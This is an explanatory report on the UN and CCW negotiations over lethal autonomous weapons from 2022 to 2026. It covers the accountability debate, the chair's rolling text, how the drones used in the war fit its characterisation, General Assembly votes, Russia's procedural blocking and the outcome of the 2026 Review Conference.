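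In 2022, Cuba told Russia it was confused about how a weapon could operate without any human involvement while a human remained accountable for what it did. Russia answered that the person who decides to use the weapon is responsible. Cuba replied that the state is also responsible for the actions of people under its jurisdiction. The campaign Stop Killer Robots similarly argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon that nobody meaningfully controls.

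The accountability gap is clearest in criminal law. To convict someone of attacking civilians, a court generally has to establish intent. A commander who sends a drone to look for tanks may not have intended to kill a family in a van, and a court cannot try the software.

In one of the two best-known cases from the war, existing law already prohibited the order to attack the Zaporizhzhia petrol station if the station was not a military objective, whatever the software did afterwards. The other case, the reported test near Bakhmut, is harder to judge because the drones sent back no video. An investigator would have had little evidence if one of the dead had been a civilian.

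Some delegations also objected that the term "human control" does not appear in humanitarian law. According to Varella, Pakistan replied in March 2026 that the group should judge its safeguards by whether they address present problems, not by whether treaties already contain the words. The ICRC added that a text that merely restated the law would miss its purpose.

### The rolling text

From 2024, these arguments became disputes over the wording of a draft. The group's 2022 report had contained almost nothing of substance because the group deleted details that a few states rejected, as *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022) describes. In 2023, the parties gave the group three years to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In 2024, In den Bosch put forward a draft, which became known as the rolling text, and revised it after each round.

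The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts called boxes:

- Box I describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is.
- Box II restates existing humanitarian law.
- Box III contains prohibitions and the rules on human judgement and control.
- Box IV deals with legal reviews, testing, training and bias.
- Box V deals with responsibility, including the investigation of incidents.

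Box III prohibits using weapons that nobody can use lawfully or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with the law. It does not define the phrase but lists measures that states "should" take: limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks; preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission; and making sure that someone can deactivate it in time.

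This was already weaker than the draft of 8 November 2024, which, as Digital Watch notes, would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without such control and judgement. The December 2025 text only recommends the measures.

In den Bosch issued a full revision on 12 May 2025. At the September 2025 session he rewrote only Box I, on 3 and 4 September. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegations spent much of the week on the characterisation and the meaning of the control phrase. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found both still unresolved after the session. Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked for a broad characterisation, so that later prohibitions would cover as many weapons as possible.

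The war's drones help to explain two changes in the December revision. According to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), the revision restored the word "identify" beside "select and engage", and some observers feared that this would narrow the text. If an operator marks five vehicles and the software decides which one to hit, the software selects and engages the target, but the operator arguably identified it. The revision also moved the control phrase from Box II, which restates existing law, to Box III. This suited the states that denied the law already required human control.

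### "Control and human judgment"

In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations thought too weak. By 1 September the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, had changed the word order to "control and human judgment" because some delegations found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. The United States welcomed the change.

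The new order leaves open who or what exercises the control. The United States reads it as allowing a person to judge beforehand what the law requires and then rely on automated limits, such as a timer or a geographical boundary, to carry out that judgement. Stop Killer Robots insisted that people must exercise the control, though it agreed that this need not mean constant direct control. Both accept a drone that continues after losing its link, but they disagree about whether programming its limits in advance is enough.

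The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of the final session, and the text kept the reversed phrase. Human Rights Watch welcomed the text's characterisation of autonomous weapons and its restrictions on those that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Of these, traceability matters most to the accountability argument, because an investigator who can't reconstruct why a drone chose its target will struggle to decide who was at fault.

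The text also lacks two measures that the ICRC (2026) again recommended in a working paper for the session: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that the others may target only objects that are military by nature. The remaining provisions are not binding. Türkiye stated that the word "must" in the text only reflected obligations each state already had (United Nations transcript, 4 September).

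### Three drones under the agreed text

The text's characterisation of an autonomous weapon determines which of the war's drones it covers. The December 2025 version characterises such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

An ordinary FPV drone is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, because a pilot finds the target, chooses it and steers the drone into it. If the link fails, the attack usually fails too.

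A loitering munition that searches an area and attacks a tank it has found falls within the December text's characterisation of an autonomous weapon, even if its crew set it to look only for tanks. The text specifies that setting the parameters of a target does not exclude a weapon from the characterisation. Before the adoption in September 2026, in den Bosch recorded the same understanding, that a weapon remains autonomous if people give it only a category of targets and it selects which objects to attack.

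The drone with terminal guidance is the difficult case. The December text does not cover it because of the word "and", since the pilot identifies and selects the tank and the software only engages it. If the text had used "or" instead, it would have covered the drone. The wording still left some doubt, because it depends on what a weapon *can* do, and newer guidance software can recognise vehicles by itself. Someone could also argue that a pilot who frames a tank on a screen is only setting parameters.

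The 2026 negotiators dealt with this by excluding a system from the characterisation when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined the "specific target or specific group of targets". United Nations transcripts show that Nigeria supported adding "specific" before "group". Under this wording, a drone is excluded if its pilot has chosen one tank as the target, however capable the drone's software is.

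Brazil worried that the exclusion was too broad, because a person might choose a target and then release a weapon into circumstances nobody could predict. It wanted the person to have also determined the circumstances of the attack. Israel replied that what mattered was who determines the target, and Singapore added that an operator can anticipate circumstances but not determine them. An FPV pilot who locks onto a target in the last kilometre would normally meet even Brazil's requirement. The requirement would matter more for a drone sent after a particular vehicle, which might have driven into a market by the time the drone arrived.

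Norway tried to establish how large a "group" could be. It considered a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road to be a specific group, even if nobody had singled out each tank, but not three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield, even if the operator knew who they were. In den Bosch's final explanation was similar and used the example of a particular formation that the attackers had identified.

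Whether a drone counts as an autonomous weapon can therefore depend on how it is used. If its developers described it correctly, the Saker Scout would be an autonomous weapon while it searched for tanks by itself, but not when its pilot picked the tank.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify. If the petrol station was the specific target, Russia could argue that the software chose only the point of impact and that the drone was not an autonomous weapon. If the operator entered a location and a list of object types, the drone falls within the characterisation.

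## Why did the issue go to the UN General Assembly, and what did its resolutions achieve?

Supporters of new rules took the issue to the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority vote, whereas a single government could block the talks in Geneva. Between 2023 and 2025 the Assembly adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons, each with more than 150 votes in favour. They led to a report and a round of consultations, but not to treaty negotiations. The decision to start negotiations remained with the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, who agreed in November 2026 to draft an instrument but did not agree on whether it would be binding.

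### How Russia held up the Geneva meetings

When the GGE met on 7 March 2022, Russia refused to let the session begin formally. It complained of discrimination because sanctions imposed after the invasion had made it harder for experts to travel from Moscow. According to Acheson, Switzerland replied that its travel restrictions would not keep Russian officials out, and Germany said that Russia had chosen not to send anyone from Moscow. Britain pointed out that it and a few other states had been unable to attend the Review Conference three months earlier because of pandemic rules, but had not held up that meeting.

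After two of the five days, the Brazilian chair, Flávio Soares Damico, moved the discussion into informal session. Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* reports that Damico supported keeping the webcast on, but Russia blocked that too. The two lost days were a fifth of the group's time for the year. The campaign reported a growing sense that a separate process with different rules was inevitable.

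In November 2024 Russia did much the same to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties, this time over the role of observers. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if each non-governmental group spoke just once, informally, after the states had finished, and without politicising the meeting. Ukraine, the United States, Germany, Austria and others refused. Austria said that delegations could already raise a point of order against a statement they thought improper.

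The dispute, like a similar one the year before, took up almost all of the first day of the three-day meeting, which went ahead informally. In 2025, the parties avoided a repeat by agreeing to a shortened format. They skipped the general debate, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

### What a vote in New York can do

Russia has one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. But the Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so even a large majority can't oblige a government to give up a weapon or negotiate about one. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, an article from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, describes the Assembly as a venue for moral and political pressure.

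The Assembly also includes states that never joined the CCW. It can discuss matters that get little attention in the GGE, which concentrates on humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists ethics, human rights and the risk of an arms race among these matters.

A majority of states could go further and use the Assembly to launch treaty negotiations. Acheson notes that states negotiated the ban on nuclear weapons this way, and the bans on landmines and cluster munitions in independent processes. Russia could not veto such a treaty, but it could decline to join, as every nuclear-armed state has done with the nuclear ban. The resolutions on autonomous weapons stopped well short of launching negotiations.

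### Three resolutions and a draft

| Text | Main request | Votes for–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 152–4–11 |
| Resolution 79/62, December 2024 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 166–3–15 |
| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | That the CCW complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 164–6–7 |
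| Draft resolution, October 2026 | That the CCW move on to negotiations | 163–5–9 (First Committee only) |

In resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather the views of governments and to invite those of the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. It also guaranteed another debate by putting the subject on the next year's agenda. In the cautious preamble, the Assembly acknowledged that new technologies might help to protect civilians in some circumstances, and praised the GGE's work. The Secretary-General's report, published in August 2024, reflected 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, according to Human Rights Watch.

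Austria and 27 co-sponsors proposed the second resolution. It noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a binding treaty, but it did not open negotiations on one. Human Rights Watch blames a small number of states for this, above all the United States, which "vigorously opposed" a negotiating mandate. The sponsors settled for consultations in New York, open to all UN members, campaigners, scientists and companies.

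The consultations took place in May 2025. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record, Russia later said that the consultations had merely repeated well-known positions and that few states had taken part. Russia had opposed them from the start, so it was not a neutral judge. But their purpose was to discuss the Secretary-General's report and improve understanding, and they had no power to draft rules.

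With the third resolution, the sponsors turned back to Geneva. The text called on the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN's entry for the resolution, gives the final vote as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

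The October 2026 draft resolution was firmer. In the First Committee, 163 states backed its call for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The committee voted on 29 October, less than three weeks before the Review Conference.

Support therefore held at about 165 states while the request grew from consultations to negotiations. An "instrument" can also be a voluntary text, so this support doesn't mean that 163 governments wanted a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number that did at 98, as of the middle of the Review Conference.

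### Why did Ukraine and its neighbours abstain in 2024?

UN General Assembly roll calls show that Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania all voted in favour in December 2023 but abstained a year later in the vote on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). None of the six seems to have given a public reason.

The war alone can't explain the change, since it was already in its second year when they voted yes. But the text had also changed, from a resolution requesting a report in 2023 to one in 2024 that created a second forum in New York and drew attention to the calls for a treaty. According to Varella, Poland told the CCW meeting in November 2024 that the convention was the right place for the subject. But France, Britain and the United States took the same view and still voted for the 2024 resolution.

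The six may also have wanted to keep their military options open. Human Rights Watch noted that many of the abstaining states were investing heavily in military AI. Ukraine, which began buying AI-enhanced drones in quantity that year, had more to lose from early restrictions than almost any other country. The six were also cautious about restricting other weapons. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records that in November 2023 all of them except Lithuania abstained in committee on a resolution about the treaty banning cluster munitions.

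Yet the threat from Russia did not lead all its neighbours to abstain, as Finland and Norway voted for the 2024 resolution. The six probably disliked a text that pointed towards a treaty while they were arming against Russia, but this is an inference from their votes.

The number of abstentions fell from fifteen to seven in 2025, so some of the six states seem to have returned to the majority. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* does not include any of the six among the states that explained their votes that year, though Britain spoke for a group whose members the document does not list. In October 2026 none of the six voted against the draft.

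### Russia, the United States, India and China

Russia voted against the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and the 2026 draft. Explaining its vote in November 2023, it called the GGE "the only and best forum" and accused the sponsors of trying to undermine it by moving the subject to the UN. It also complained that the text overlooked the weapons' advantages.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) repeated these points a year later, on 6 November. It also accused the sponsors of launching a parallel discussion "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity", and said the GGE was already inclusive and its rules of procedure let all interested parties take part. On 13 November, in Geneva, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted what observers could do.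 The United States shared the concern that a second forum might divide the discussion. The concern was reasonable, but it was less convincing from Russia, which kept interrupting the first forum.

The United States moved from supporting the resolutions to opposing them. In 2023 it voted yes, saying the requested report might help the GGE. But it said it opposed any parallel process and thought it was too early to negotiate a binding instrument. It voted yes again in 2024, after the dispute over the negotiating mandate. In October 2026 it voted no, together with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

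The 2026 draft called for negotiations, so this vote was partly consistent with what the United States had said three years earlier. But its resistance had also broadened. According to the UN, in December 2025 it voted against a separate resolution on military AI that arranged informal exchanges in Geneva.

India, by contrast, moved towards support. It voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second and supported the third in committee. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), India's mission to the UN thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. India still considered the CCW the right forum, and it abstained on a paragraph about international law because it did not think human rights law was within the committee's remit. The third resolution directed work back to the CCW, which probably made it easier for India to accept.

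China abstained in 2023 and 2024. Its position in Geneva suggests that it objected more to the forum and the scope than to a treaty. Varella reports that in November 2024 China supported negotiating a "concise international legal instrument" if states first agreed on a definition of these weapons, and that it preferred to negotiate in the CCW. Under China's narrow definition, such a treaty might cover very few weapons.

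### Back to Geneva

The GGE's mandate, which according to the UN left the nature of any instrument open, ran out in 2026. The parties therefore had to decide at the Seventh Review Conference that November whether the next step would be a treaty.

Support for negotiating was growing by then. In September 2025, 42 states had declared they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, the GGE chair's draft. Brazil tabled a joint paper at that November's meeting of the parties, and Stop Killer Robots noted that some of the states behind it had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties.

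Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a web article summarising Guardian reporting. Britain did not join them. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding instrument, and the Americans largely wanted to leave controls to individual states.

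On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule. His draft mandate provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, and still aimed at a protocol. According to Løvold, Belgium had warned that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would damage confidence in the CCW, which had not produced a new protocol since 2003. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not commit them to a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

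The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on Friday the 20th, but delegations were still negotiating that evening. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) named Russia among the states that were stalling and reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. Just before five the next morning, the attempt to agree on a treaty mandate collapsed over Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which again relies on the Guardian.

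The parties instead told the GGE to develop an instrument by consensus. The Japanese news site jpjj.jp (2026) reports that the work will continue until 2028 and that the group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. So the conference kept Schialer's end date but dropped the commitment to a protocol. Because the GGE also works by consensus, Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a binding text.

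The campaign's own test, by which states should have rejected this mandate, seems too strict. In 2021 the parties had asked the group only for "possible measures", and in 2023 for elements of an instrument, so a mandate to draft the instrument itself is a small advance. A finished draft could also help states that later decide to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. But the majorities in New York had not changed the result on the main question, because the governments that lost those votes could still block a decision in Geneva.

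Ukraine's position at the conference is uncertain. According to a second-hand account, the Guardian placed it among the states open to a new protocol, along with other European and NATO states, China and Iran. No known Ukrainian statement confirms this. Being open to a protocol would be compatible with Ukraine's abstention in 2024, because in the CCW Ukraine, like Russia, could veto any wording it could not accept.
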